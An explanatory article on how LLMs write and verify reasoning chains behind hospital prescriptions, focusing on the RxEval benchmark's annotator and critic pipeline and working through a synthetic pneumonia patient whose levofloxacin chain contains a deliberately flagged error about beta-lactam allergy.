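# Using language models to write and check the reasoning behind prescriptions

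## Why the reasons for a prescription are reconstructed, and what checking them means

Large language models (LLMs), the software behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can read a hospital patient's record and write out a reason for each drug that a clinician ordered. Researchers ask models for these reasons because the record often lacks them. The model usually writes a reasoning chain, which is a series of steps that each link a fact from the record to an inference, ending with the prescription. For example, a chain for an antibiotic might link consolidation on a chest X-ray to pneumonia, pneumonia to the need for an antibiotic, and a penicillin allergy to the choice of a drug outside the penicillin family. A reasoning chain is one type of rationale, the term for any written explanation of a decision.

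The annotator is the LLM that writes the chain. The verifier is the model or program that checks it, often a second call to an LLM with different instructions. How much to trust the chains depends on what the verifier checks for and how often it misses it.

### What the record holds and what it leaves out

A patient record, or electronic health record, is a hospital's ongoing record of one person's care. It contains clinicians' notes, laboratory results, imaging reports, procedures and medication orders, with their times. An order gives the drug, the dose and the route (such as by mouth or into a vein). In many systems it does not have to give the indication, which is the problem the drug is meant to treat. *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* (2019) reports that medication safety organisations have recommended adding the indication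 for nearly four decades. Progress has been slow, and the barriers the paper lists are lack of time, badly designed software, worries about confidentiality and doubt that the extra step is worth it.

Medication records omit the indication far more often than the dose. *Completeness of medication information in admission notes from emergency departments* (2023) reports that notes covering 8,604 medications gave a dose for 98.5% of them and an indication for 59.9%. In *Documentation of antimicrobial indication and duration in electronic health records*, Moccia, Arvinte and colleagues (2025) examined 136 antimicrobial prescriptions at a rehabilitation hospital that did not require prescribers to give an indication, and also found that documentation of indications was incomplete.

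Discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, explain prescriptions somewhat better, but the explanation can be hard to find. The organisers of a 2018 text-mining competition supplied 303 summaries, marked wherever the text linked a drug to its dose, frequency, reason or other details. The counts for this set in *Adverse drug events and medication relation extraction in electronic health records* (Christopoulou, Tran and colleagues, 2019) add up to 5,159 links between a drug and a reason. *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models* (2026) reports 16,223 drug mentions in the same summaries, so at most about a third of the mentions have a stated reason. This may understate how many of the drugs are explained, since a summary may name a drug several times and explain it once. A dose usually appears beside the drug's name, but about 30% of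 the reason links cross a sentence boundary, compared with 7% of all links.

Some reasons are missing because the person writing the order didn't know them. Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023) reviewed 21 studies in *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* and reported that junior doctors frequently transcribe inpatient orders without necessarily knowing what the drug is for. *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications* (2017) raises the problem of prescribers starting treatment before they have a diagnosis. In *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that the reasons typed into a free-text box on antibiotic orders at Oxfordshire hospitals included uncertain entries such as "sepsis?source".

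Requiring prescribers to record an indication doesn't always produce an accurate one. In one study in the review by Feather and colleagues, prescribers typed nonsense into the indication field to get past an approval system. In another, indications picked from a list were less accurate than those typed freely.

### MIMIC-IV

Much of the research on reconstructed reasons uses MIMIC-IV, a de-identified dataset from a US tertiary hospital (one that takes complex cases on referral). *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well LLMs prescribe, draws on MIMIC-IV's demographics, clinical notes, laboratory results, radiology reports and medication orders. Researchers work with the data under an agreement that forbids any attempt to re-identify people. This protects the patients, but it also means that outside researchers can't ask prescribers about their reasons.

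The dataset also shows why a diagnosis for the whole stay is a poor substitute for the reason behind a prescription. A prescribing timepoint is a moment at which a clinician orders one or more drugs. Chen and colleagues compared the sets of drugs ordered at different timepoints within one admission using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of drugs in both sets divided by the number in either. A value of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no drugs. The mean was 0.054. Orders a day or two apart have almost nothing in common, so a single diagnosis for the admission can hardly explain them all.

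### Inferred reasons against stated ones

Researchers were guessing at indications long before LLMs, mostly from diagnosis codes, the standard labels (ICD codes) that hospitals and doctors attach to visits for billing and statistics. In *Assessing the accuracy of using diagnostic codes from administrative data*, Wong, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2018) tested these guesses on 77,700 antidepressant prescriptions from an electronic prescribing system in Quebec, which required physicians to enter at least one reason for each prescription. They looked for a diagnosis code that matched the physician's reason within three days of each prescription.

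The codes missed most of the prescriptions for each of the 13 indications. They identified 31.2% of those for anxiety and stress disorders (the best result), 26.5% of those for depression, and 1.3% of those for sexual dysfunction. When a prescription had a depression code, the code was right 80% of the time, but 56% of all the prescriptions were for depression, so even codes assigned at random would often have been right.

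Results were similar for antibiotics prescribed at discharge. In *Unraveling indications for discharge antibiotics*, Prasad, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) read 300 charts at Stanford and compared the reason in the notes with two shortcuts. Billing codes agreed with the notes in 28% of cases, and the indication a clinician had entered for the last antibiotic order during the stay agreed in 84%. The second shortcut involves much less guessing because it carries forward a clinician's own statement from an earlier order. The notes are also a weaker reference standard than the one used in Quebec because, as Prasad and colleagues acknowledge, they may not fully capture how the clinician decided.

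Language models are already good at a related task, reading reasons that someone wrote down. Yuan and colleagues trained one to sort the Oxfordshire free-text reasons into types of infection. Measured against clinical researchers' labels, it had an F1 score of 0.97, where the maximum is 1 and both missed and wrong labels lower the score. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes an LLM that extracted the stated reasons for stopping a drug. A medical expert confirmed 95 of 100 sampled reasons for diabetes drugs and 96 of 100 for statins.

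Those extraction scores don't carry over to reconstruction, because a reconstructed reason is a proposal about something the page leaves out, and a reviewer can't point to it there as they can with an extracted one. The Quebec and Stanford comparisons are the right kind of test for reconstruction, but they tested codes and order fields, not LLMs, so they don't show how often an LLM's reconstruction would match what the prescriber had in mind.

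### What people do with reconstructed reasons

One use is building test questions. If a chain spells out why a drug suits a patient, a question writer can alter one step to get a tempting wrong answer, which is roughly how RxEval works. Another is training, where developers pair records with written rationales so that a model learns to produce the reasoning along with the drug. The third is helping clinicians review more prescribing than they could by reading charts. Prasad and colleagues used the carried-forward indication to check antibiotic choice and duration against hospital guidelines for selected infections across 3,414 hospital stays.

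A wrong reason matters more in some of these uses than in others. For a test question, it mostly matters that the drug is right for the patient, even if the prescriber had a different reason. A wrong reason matters more in antibiotic review, because the right length of treatment depends on the diagnosis. The Stanford guidelines allow up to seven days for hospital-acquired pneumonia and three to five for an uncomplicated urinary infection, so a reviewer who has the wrong reason may approve a course that is too long or question one that is fine. In training, a wrong but plausible reason is arguably worse still, because the model will learn to repeat it.

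### Four questions about a chain

People who say that a verifier has "checked" a chain may mean any of four things. The examples below are invented, though two of them use facts from the studies above.

A chain of reasoning is grounded, or faithful to the record, if every fact it cites appears in the record with the right value and time. If a chain for a potassium supplement cites a blood potassium of 2.9 at 06:00 but the laboratory reported 3.9, the chain fails, however sensible it sounds. A careful reader with little medical training could catch this error by looking up the result.

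A chain of reasoning is coherent if each inference follows from the cited facts and the earlier steps. Suppose a patient had a CT scan at 09:00 and a doctor ordered an antibiotic at 10:00. A chain that gives both times correctly and concludes that the scan showed an infection is not coherent. The cited facts show only that the scan came first, and the annotator has treated that sequence as cause and effect.

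*Is the drug medically justified?* A chain of reasoning can follow from the facts it cites and still lead to the wrong drug. Suppose a patient is confined to bed after surgery, which raises the risk of blood clots, and the chain leads to enoxaparin, an anti-clotting drug. The facts are correct and the inference is reasonable, but the chain omits the patient's severe kidney impairment. Chen and colleagues note that heparin is safe in that condition and enoxaparin is not. This question overlaps with coherence, because even the step from an X-ray finding to pneumonia takes medical knowledge.

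*Was this the prescriber's actual reason?* Trazodone is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for sleep. If a record mentions both low mood and bad nights, an annotator asked to explain an order for trazodone might infer depression from the low mood, then explain the order by noting that trazodone is approved for depression. The facts are in the record, the steps follow and the drug is defensible, so the chain passes the first three questions. It may well fail the fourth, because in the Quebec data 82% of trazodone prescriptions were for sleeping disorders and about 10% were for depression.

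A verifier that reads the same record can't repair that, because the deciding information isn't in it. Nor can a panel of physicians, who can say whether the drug was reasonable but not what a colleague was thinking. The best evidence is what the prescriber stated at the time, and where a junior doctor copied out the order without knowing its purpose, even that may not exist. (Whether a model's explanation reflects what drove the model's own answer is a separate matter, which Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, test. They also use the word "faithfulness" for it, which invites confusion with grounding.)

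### Misses and false alarms

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. Its miss rate is the share of faulty chains that it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound chains that it flags as faulty. Both rates apply equally to single steps. Take 100 invented chains, of which 20 are faulty and 80 are sound, and give them to three verifiers:

| Verifier | Faulty chains flagged (of 20) | Sound chains flagged (of 80) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
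|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks with some skill | 15 | 8 | 5/20 = 25% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 0/20 = 0% | 80/80 = 100% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% |

The second verifier has a miss rate of zero because it rejects every chain, which makes it useless for telling faulty chains from sound ones and leaves no chains to use. A low miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that a verifier is useful. The first verifier makes both kinds of mistakes, but only 5 of the 77 chains it accepts are faulty, which reduces the share of faulty chains from 20% to about 6.5%.

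The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common faults are. If the skilled verifier checked 1,000 chains at the same two rates, and only 20 were faulty, it would flag 15 of those and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only about 13% of its flags would point to a real fault. A clinician who had to follow up each flag would probably stop reading them.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when a detector misses most cases of something rare. In the Quebec data, diagnosis codes correctly indicated whether the reason was sexual dysfunction for 77,468 of 77,700 prescriptions (99.7%), but they missed 225 of the 228 that physicians had written for that reason.

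Calculating either rate requires knowing which chains are faulty, either from expert labels or because researchers planted the errors. The faults also have to be labelled by kind, because a verifier might catch nearly every invented laboratory value and still accept most of the unjustified drugs, and a single miss rate would hide the difference. For the fourth question, nobody can calculate a miss rate from records that lack the prescriber's own reason.

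## How RxEval writes a reasoning chain for a known prescription

Each question in RxEval describes a patient's hospital stay up to some moment and lists several drugs. The model being tested has to pick the ones that clinicians ordered at that moment. To write tempting wrong options, Chen and colleagues first need a reason for each right one, so they show an LLM the order and have it write the reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 models do all the LLM work in the pipeline, from sorting the notes to checking the finished reasoning chains.

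### The profile and the timeline

The annotator works from two documents, a patient profile and a timeline. The profile gives the person's age, allergies, medical history, home medications, history of the present illness and examination on arrival. A GPT-5 model extracts it from the clinical note. The model is instructed to keep only what was true before the hospital stay, to copy phrases where it can and to write "Unknown" when the note doesn't give the information. The timeline covers the stay and stops just before the timepoint. It lists procedures, laboratory results, imaging reports and the drugs that clinicians started or stopped, each with a date and time.

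Both documents affect how well models do on the finished questions. GPT-5-Mini's F1 score fell from 71.3 to 62.9 out of 100 when Chen and colleagues removed the profile, and to 63.9 when they removed the timeline instead. Random guessing scores 31.3, so GPT-5-Mini still did much better than chance without knowing anything that had happened in hospital, even though at least one drug in every question should depend on what happened there.

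The profile also draws on the discharge summary, which a doctor finishes knowing how the case turned out. The history of the present illness comes from this document, and the prompt lets the model take home medications from its "Brief Hospital Course", which recounts the stay. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much such text helps models identify diagnoses. They showed four LLMs different versions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models got 25.4% right from a reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gap about as wide. Some of the extra information is probably what any doctor would have learned at the bedside, but MIMIC-IV doesn't preserve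 that separately, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

They tested diagnosis, not prescribing, but the same leak could affect a reasoning chain. If a history written at discharge reads like a case of pneumonia, an annotator can cite it to justify an antibiotic that a doctor started before the cause of the fever was known. A verifier that compares the chain with the profile will find the cited fact there and accept it.

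Timestamps can also let a chain cite information the prescriber didn't have yet. For most results, MIMIC-IV records both when the test took place and when the result became readable. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosis at the point of admission, puts the median delay at 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports. A timeline built on the time of the test would let a chain cite a scan whose report the prescriber hadn't seen. The problem may be worse for procedures. Chen and colleagues can't publish real patients under the data agreement, so they supply a synthetic one. The only procedure in his timeline is listed at 00:00, probably because the dataset gives its date without a time. If procedures are recorded this way, a chain for a morning order could cite one done that afternoon.

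### Which orders get a chain

Many hospital orders have no interesting reason behind them. Someone who takes a blood pressure tablet at home usually goes on taking it, and hospitals give many inpatients something to prevent clots. Chen and colleagues wanted moments at which a clinician was responding to events, so a GPT-5 model sorts every drug at a candidate timepoint into one of three classes:

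- **Newly reasoned:** a new drug, or a significant change of dose or route, that a specific event in the timeline prompted. The model has to name the event and its time.
- **Continuation:** a home medication that carries on in hospital with no new trigger.
- **Routine:** an order that follows a protocol, such as standard clot prevention or a vaccine.

Chen and colleagues keep a timepoint if at least one of its drugs is newly reasoned and can't be justified without pointing to an event in hospital. They exclude timepoints at which the same drug name appears twice, then sample from the early, middle and late thirds of each stay. They started with 11,257 candidate timepoints and ended with 1,547 questions, about 14%, though sampling and later checks account for some of the reduction.

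If any drug ordered at a given moment is newly reasoned, the annotator has to explain every drug ordered at that moment. In the synthetic example, the patient is a 68-year-old man with pneumonia, a history of rash from penicillins, chronic kidney disease, gout and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which he takes the anti-clotting drug warfarin. At 14:00 on the third day of his stay, the drugs that count as correct are levofloxacin (an antibiotic), enoxaparin, allopurinol and amlodipine. Only levofloxacin is clearly newly reasoned. Allopurinol, for gout, and amlodipine, for blood pressure, are on his list of home medications, and the enoxaparin dose, 40 mg, is standard for preventing clots.

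### What the annotator returns

The annotator receives the profile, the timeline and the orders, with their doses and routes. Its task, in the words of the prompt, is to "trace the clinical reasoning from patient data to prescribing decision". For each drug it returns a list of steps, and each step has five fields:

- `step`: the step's number
- `fact`: something from the profile or the timeline
- `source`: where the fact is, such as the laboratory results at a given date and time
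- `depends_on`: the numbers of the earlier steps that this one builds on, or nothing if it is a starting point
- `inference`: what the fact implies when combined with those earlier steps

A summary of two or three sentences then gives the overall reason for the order. This format makes a chain much easier to check than a paragraph of prose. The sources help in checking grounding, and the inferences and the links between steps help in checking coherence.

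Under the prompt's rules, the annotator also can't cite a drug's own order as evidence for that drug. Otherwise, a chain could justify levofloxacin only by pointing out that a doctor ordered it. If one drug supports another at the same timepoint, as when a patient on corticosteroids gets a drug to protect the stomach, the chain should refer to the main drug. The annotator must not invent facts, and it must return an empty chain if the timeline contains no supporting evidence.

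That last rule is the annotator's only way to decline, and it is awkward for home medications. The synthetic patient's profile lists gout and a home prescription for allopurinol, but the timeline contains nothing about gout. A strict reading of the rule would give allopurinol an empty chain, while a looser one would allow a single step that cites the profile. Either way, the chain then goes to the critic, another GPT-5 call that checks it and can send it back for rewriting.

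### A chain for levofloxacin

Of the drugs in the synthetic question, levofloxacin is the one that needs a proper argument. The chain below is an invented example, not RxEval output. It uses facts about the synthetic patient, and its last step contains a deliberate mistake. Step 2 mentions procalcitonin, a substance in the blood that rises in bacterial infections.

| Step | Fact | Source | Depends on | Inference |
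|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dense consolidation in the right lower lobe | Timeline: radiology, 15 March, 09:22 | – | He has pneumonia and needs an antibiotic. |
| 2 | White cells fell from 18.6 to 11.8 K/µL and procalcitonin from 4.8 to 1.2 ng/mL | Timeline: laboratory results, 15 March, 08:45, and 17 March, 06:15 | 1 | The infection is responding, so treatment by mouth is reasonable. |
| 3 | Intravenous ceftriaxone ended | Timeline: ended prescriptions, 17 March, 10:00 | 1, 2 | He needs an oral antibiotic to finish the course. |
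| 4 | Allergy to penicillins (rash) | Profile: allergies | 3 | The allergy rules out beta-lactams, so levofloxacin 750 mg by mouth is the right choice. |

The summary might read: "He was recovering from pneumonia and ready for oral treatment. Levofloxacin was chosen because his penicillin allergy rules out beta-lactams."

Every fact in the table is in the record at the stated time, so the chain is grounded. The first three steps are reasonably sound. Clinicians also switched the patient from intravenous pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, to tablets at 10:00 that morning, which fits a general move to oral treatment.

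The chain goes wrong at step 4. Beta-lactams are a large family of antibiotics that includes both penicillins and cephalosporins. The patient had just had two days of ceftriaxone, which is a cephalosporin. The signs of infection were falling, and the timeline records no reaction. Whoever was treating him evidently didn't think a penicillin rash ruled out the whole family.

They had good grounds, because cross-reactions between penicillins and cephalosporins depend mainly on whether the drugs have similar side chains (groups of atoms attached to the core of the molecule), according to *The state and consideration for skin test of β-lactam antibiotics in pediatrics*. Doctors can give ceftriaxone even to patients who have had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, from a penicillin. A tip sheet from the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) cites a study that tested 252 people with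 immediate penicillin allergy. Ninety-five reacted to cephalosporins with side chains like those of penicillins, and only four reacted to cephalosporins with different side chains, a group that includes ceftriaxone. When doctors avoid the whole family, the substitutes tend to act on a wider range of bacteria, cause more side effects and carry a greater risk of selecting resistant strains, according to *Cefazolin as an alternative in patients with a history of penicillin allergy*.

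It's an easy mistake to make. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a levofloxacin chain for a different patient, who has pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and end-stage kidney disease. In that chain, too, the allergy rules out beta-lactams. A cautious doctor might reason that way about someone who has never taken a cephalosporin, but it makes no sense for a patient who has just tolerated one.

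Step 4 overstates what the allergy rules out. The allergy does rule out amoxicillin-clavulanate, a common oral choice that contains a penicillin, but an oral cephalosporin would still be possible. If step 4 were corrected, the chain would no longer lead to levofloxacin, the drug on the order.

The chain also leaves out azithromycin, another antibiotic. Clinicians switched it to tablets on 16 March, and the timeline never lists it as stopped. The chain doesn't explain the levofloxacin dose either, although the kidneys clear levofloxacin and the patient's aren't working well.

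### What knowing the answer does

There is a good case for showing the annotator the order, because this keeps the reasoning chain on the decision the clinician made. Several drugs are often reasonable at once. If the clinician ordered levofloxacin, an LLM choosing for itself might settle on doxycycline and explain that choice well, but its chain would be no use for a question about levofloxacin. Such disagreements would probably be common. On the finished questions, GPT-5 picked exactly the ordered set 48.7% of the time, the highest rate of the 16 models that Chen and colleagues tested, even though the options included the right drugs.

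The drawback is that every chain is an after-the-fact rationale, written by someone or something that already knows the decision. This concern predates current LLMs. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) called a model's explanation "reasoning" only if the model wrote it without seeing the predicted answer, and "rationalization" if the model had seen it.

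The synthetic patient's enoxaparin order is an example of how this can go wrong. His INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, was 2.3 that morning. That is within the usual target range for someone taking warfarin for atrial fibrillation, although clinicians had stopped his warfarin two days earlier. The timeline also contains an order for preventive heparin from the first day, with no sign that anyone stopped it. The team may have seen the INR falling and wanted to keep him protected against clots, enoxaparin may have been replacing the heparin, or somebody may have ordered it by mistake. An annotator that has been shown the order could write a tidy chain citing the acute illness, the obesity and the stopped warfarin, even though nothing in the record makes that explanation more likely than the others.

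Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that writing plausible rationales isn't evidence of explanation, because a system that only narrates known outcomes could do it just as well. One test Wang suggests is withholding or swapping the outcome to see whether the account changes. For RxEval, that could mean telling the annotator that the 14:00 order was for doxycycline instead of levofloxacin. If the resulting chain were just as neat, the neatness of the levofloxacin chain would be very weak evidence of why the doctor chose that drug. It would be reassuring if the annotator repeatedly returned empty chains for badly chosen drugs.

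Readers may not notice the difference. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by LLMs sway both people's and LLMs' judgements of what is plausible. In that study, one prompt required a model to argue for a given answer "no matter what", and a matching prompt required it to argue against. RxEval's annotator can return an empty chain instead. But if it writes a weak chain persuasively, the critic may also be swayed, since it is an LLM too.

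Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried to measure how strongly a visible answer steers the writing. They used general chatbot questions, not medical ones. One of their measures compares how uncertain the model is about the next token (a word or part of a word) with and without the answer in view:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big]$$

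Here *Q* is the question, *A* is the answer, *R*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the chain written so far, *T* is the full chain's length in tokens, and *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. A high value means the answer makes the text much more predictable throughout, even where the text never mentions the answer.

When Peng and colleagues told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the chain shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the steering score worsened from 47.5 to 52.5 on their normalised scale. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. The score fell to 33.3 when they had the model first write an abstract outline of the reasoning and then fill it in.

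This matters for RxEval's rule that an order can't be evidence for itself. The rule removes the order from the cited facts but leaves it in the prompt, where it can still influence which facts the annotator picks. Some of that influence is harmless, since the order helps the annotator see which of dozens of laboratory results are worth discussing. But a score like the one above can't show whether the annotator picked facts because they were relevant or just because they supported the order.

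A more promising safeguard is to check whether the record supports a conclusion before writing the reasoning for it. Li and colleagues did this for the diagnoses in EarlyDx. An LLM first compared each recorded diagnosis with the information available at admission and found 30.4% of them unsupported. Another model then wrote rationales only for diagnoses with full or partial support. The audit is far from perfect. When four clinicians re-rated a sample, at least three of them agreed with the LLM in 76% of cases. Still, the auditing model doesn't have to produce a reasoning chain, so it should be less likely to find support that isn't there.

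RxEval's sorting stage partly applies the same idea, because a model has to name a triggering event before the annotator starts work. But one event for one drug is enough to keep the whole timepoint. In the synthetic case, enoxaparin reaches the annotator because the model named an event for levofloxacin.

### Turning chains into wrong options

After a timepoint's chains pass the critic, a GPT-5 model uses them to write five wrong options, or distractors. Each distractor has to target a step that a careless reader might miss or misunderstand. For example, if a reader overlooks the penicillin allergy in a pneumonia chain, amoxicillin-clavulanate looks like the obvious choice. The model gives each distractor a dose and route, and notes which step it targets, why it is tempting and why it is wrong for the patient.

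The synthetic question offers amoxicillin-clavulanate, gentamicin, metformin, warfarin and metoprolol. Gentamicin, an antibiotic, can damage the kidneys, and this patient's are already impaired. He took metformin at home for diabetes, but clinicians stopped it on the first day, when tests showed poor kidney function and raised lactate, which metformin can increase further.

Another GPT-5 call checks the five distractors, all of which have to pass. It rejects a distractor if the stated reason against it cites a fact that isn't in the patient's record, gets the drug's action wrong or relies on something like the hospital pharmacy's stock. It also rejects any that a reader could rule out without knowing about the patient. Chen and colleagues conclude that the process reliably produces options that are verifiably wrong.

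Warfarin looks less clear-cut. The synthetic patient takes it for atrial fibrillation, his INR had been falling since clinicians stopped it, and the timeline records no bleeding. Levofloxacin can strengthen warfarin's effect, which is a reason to wait, but some doctors would restart warfarin and monitor him closely. Because the answer key follows the orders, it can count a defensible drug as wrong, and it counts enoxaparin as right even though that order is puzzling.

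The distractors do expose a weakness in models, though. In 137 cases, two of Google's Gemini models chose a drug to which the patient had a documented allergy. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models avoided every such drug in 117 of those cases, so they had mostly overlooked the allergy rather than lacked the medical knowledge. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) introduces MedPIC-Bench, a benchmark that tests for a similar weakness by changing the patient instead of the drug. It checks whether a model revises its judgement when new patient details make a verified prescribing rule apply or stop applying, so the right answer depends on the rule and not on a reconstructed reasoning chain.

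In RxEval, a mistake in a chain can end up in the answer key. If the levofloxacin chain had passed with its faulty last step, the next model could have used that step to build a distractor, such as oral cefuroxime, marked wrong because the patient's allergy rules out beta-lactams. The rash is in the record and cefuroxime is a beta-lactam, so a check of those two facts would find no error. Yet doctors can give cefuroxime, like ceftriaxone, after a severe penicillin reaction. A model that chose cefuroxime on that basis would lose marks because of the chain's mistake.

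## How RxEval's critic checks the chain, and what it leaves untested

The critic is a separate GPT-5 call that receives the same profile, timeline and orders as the annotator, plus the finished chains for all the drugs at the timepoint. Chen and colleagues have it run seven checks on each chain and two on the timepoint as a whole. They add one guiding principle, that a clinically plausible chain must go back for revision if this patient's data don't support it.

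### Nine checks and three verdicts

The table shows what each check should find in the invented levofloxacin chain. The error is in the chain's last step, which concludes that a penicillin rash rules out all beta-lactams, even though the patient had just taken ceftriaxone, a beta-lactam, with no recorded reaction.

| Check | What has to be true | Levofloxacin chain |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Every cited fact is in the inputs with the right value | Passes |
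| Circularity and timing | No step cites the drug's own order or an event after the timepoint | Passes: the latest cited event is at 10:00 and the order is at 14:00 |
| Links | Each step builds on the earlier steps it names | Passes |
| Inference | Conclusions follow from the cited facts, and mere timing doesn't count as a cause | Should fail at step 4 |
| Medicine | Each inference is medically correct, and the drug suits the condition | Should fail at step 4 |
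| Sufficiency | The evidence as a whole justifies this particular drug | Should fail, because a corrected step 4 leaves other antibiotics open |
| Commitment | The chain makes a firm claim about the main reason for the drug | Passes |
| Whole timepoint: trigger | At least one chain depends on a new event in hospital | Passes |
| Whole timepoint: consistency | No two chains contradict each other about a clinical fact | Passes: the contradiction is inside one chain |

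The facts check tests grounding, the links and inference checks test coherence, and the medicine and sufficiency checks test whether the drug is justified. No check can establish the prescriber's actual reason, yet the commitment check requires a firmly stated reason.

For each fault, the critic identifies the step and picks one of nine issue types. Two are for facts that are invented or have the wrong value, and two are for steps that cite later events or the drug's own order. Three cover the reasoning: a step that doesn't build on the steps it cites, a leap in logic, and too little evidence. The last two are for chains that cast doubt on their own rationale and for empty chains. No type fits a medically wrong inference or two chains that contradict each other. A critic that spotted the mistake about beta-lactams would probably label it a logical leap. The label matters little for an individual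 chain, because the critic also describes the fault in words. But anyone counting the findings by type couldn't separate wrong pharmacology from gaps in logic.

The critic then gives each drug a verdict, and gives the timepoint an overall verdict from the same list:

- **PASS:** the facts are right, the logic is valid and the rationale is firm.
- **REVISE:** the faults look fixable, so the critic writes instructions and the annotator tries again.
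- **REJECT:** the chain is beyond repair, because it invents a core fact, reasons in a fundamentally invalid way, is empty with no triggering event, or expresses doubt about the main reason for the drug. The annotator doesn't get another try.

The prompt doesn't define how the verdicts on single drugs combine into the overall one, so it's unclear how home medications are handled. Under the sufficiency check, the critic should reject a chain with no independent triggering event. The synthetic patient took amlodipine at home for high blood pressure, and nothing in the timeline prompted the new order, so a strict critic would reject the chain for amlodipine. Yet amlodipine is one of the right answers in the synthetic question. If real questions look like this one, either the critic applies the rule loosely or a timepoint can be kept even when one of its drugs is rejected.

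### Catching the mistake about beta-lactams

A critic that only looked up facts would accept the levofloxacin chain. To catch the mistake, it has to identify ceftriaxone as a beta-lactam and connect that with the allergy. This is fairly easy here because ceftriaxone appears in step 3 and step 4 builds on step 3.

A less informative chain would be harder to fault. Suppose the annotator had left out step 3 and gone straight from the falling white cell count to the allergy. In the medicine check, the critic judges whether each inference is correct given the cited facts, which would no longer include ceftriaxone. The drug would still be in the timeline, but no check requires the critic to search the record for evidence against a chain.

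The chain has other omissions of this kind. The patient was apparently still taking azithromycin, which prolongs the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle. RemedyRepack's *Levofloxacin tablets, for oral use* (2025), a US drug label, advises against combining levofloxacin with other drugs that have this effect. It also warns of a higher risk of tendon damage in people over 60, and this patient is 68. Neither point proves that levofloxacin was the wrong choice, but a pharmacist would want to see both considered. A thorough critic might raise them under the sufficiency check, but that check is about whether the evidence in the chain is enough to support the prescription, and a one-sided selection of evidence can pass it.

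The critic might not make the connection even when ceftriaxone is in the chain. According to *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* (2021), most clinical settings withhold cephalosporins such as ceftriaxone from people with a penicillin allergy, despite the low risk. An LLM trained on clinical writing has probably processed many examples of this practice and might treat it as correct.

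The critic would also have to drop a familiar warning when a detail about the patient means it no longer applies, which LLMs find difficult. On MedPIC-Bench, the benchmark from *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, GPT-5 correctly answered 70.4% of questions where a changed detail made a drug warning apply and 61.8% where it made the warning no longer apply. GPT-5.2 scored 63.4% and 42.6%. The models often mentioned the changed detail in their written rationales but kept the old warning in their final answers. A critic might similarly note that the patient had taken ceftriaxone and still pass step 4.

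These percentages come from models answering multiple-choice questions about conditions such as age, pregnancy and kidney function. The models weren't checking someone else's reasoning, so the percentages don't estimate how often RxEval's critic would catch the mistake. A critic explicitly told to test each inference may well do better.

### No check on the dose

Each answer option in RxEval combines a drug, a dose and a route, such as levofloxacin, 750 mg, by mouth. The critic's checks concern only the drug, except that the medicine check covers any claim an inference makes about the dose. Chen and colleagues' example chain does mention that kidney disease calls for an adjustment, but a chain that gives no reason for the dose can still pass all nine checks.

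For levofloxacin, this matters because the kidneys clear the drug. Doctors usually adjust it by creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. The standard estimate for a man is the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

$$\text{clearance (mL/min)} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight (kg)}}{72 \times \text{creatinine (mg/dL)}}$$

The synthetic patient is 68, so 140 minus his age is 72, which cancels the 72 in the denominator. His creatinine that morning was 1.9, so his clearance is his weight in kilograms divided by 1.9. The profile doesn't give his weight. At 80 kg his clearance would be about 42 mL/min, and at 100 kg about 53. On RemedyRepack's label, a patient on the 750 mg regimen takes a tablet every 24 hours if his clearance is 50 or above, and every 48 hours if it is 20 to 49. This patient's clearance would reach 50 at a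 weight of 95 kg.

His body mass index (BMI) is 34, which complicates the choice of weight for the formula. The formula tends to overestimate clearance in obese people, so *Development of a decision flowchart to identify the patients need high-dose vancomycin* describes a correction for anyone with a BMI of 30 or more. The correction replaces actual weight with the ideal weight for the person's height plus 40% of the excess. A man who weighs 100 kg with a BMI of 34 is about 171 cm tall, and his adjusted weight is about 80 kg. The estimates of 42 and 53 could therefore describe the same man, and his dosing interval would depend on which weight the doctor used. With the adjusted weight and a BMI of 34, he would have to be about 186 cm tall to reach 50 mL/min.

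That suggests a tablet every 48 hours, but not conclusively. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* notes that the formula came from studies of people with stable kidney function. This patient's creatinine had fallen from 2.3 to 1.9 in two days. Creatinine levels lag behind kidney recovery, so his kidneys were probably working better than the estimate implies.

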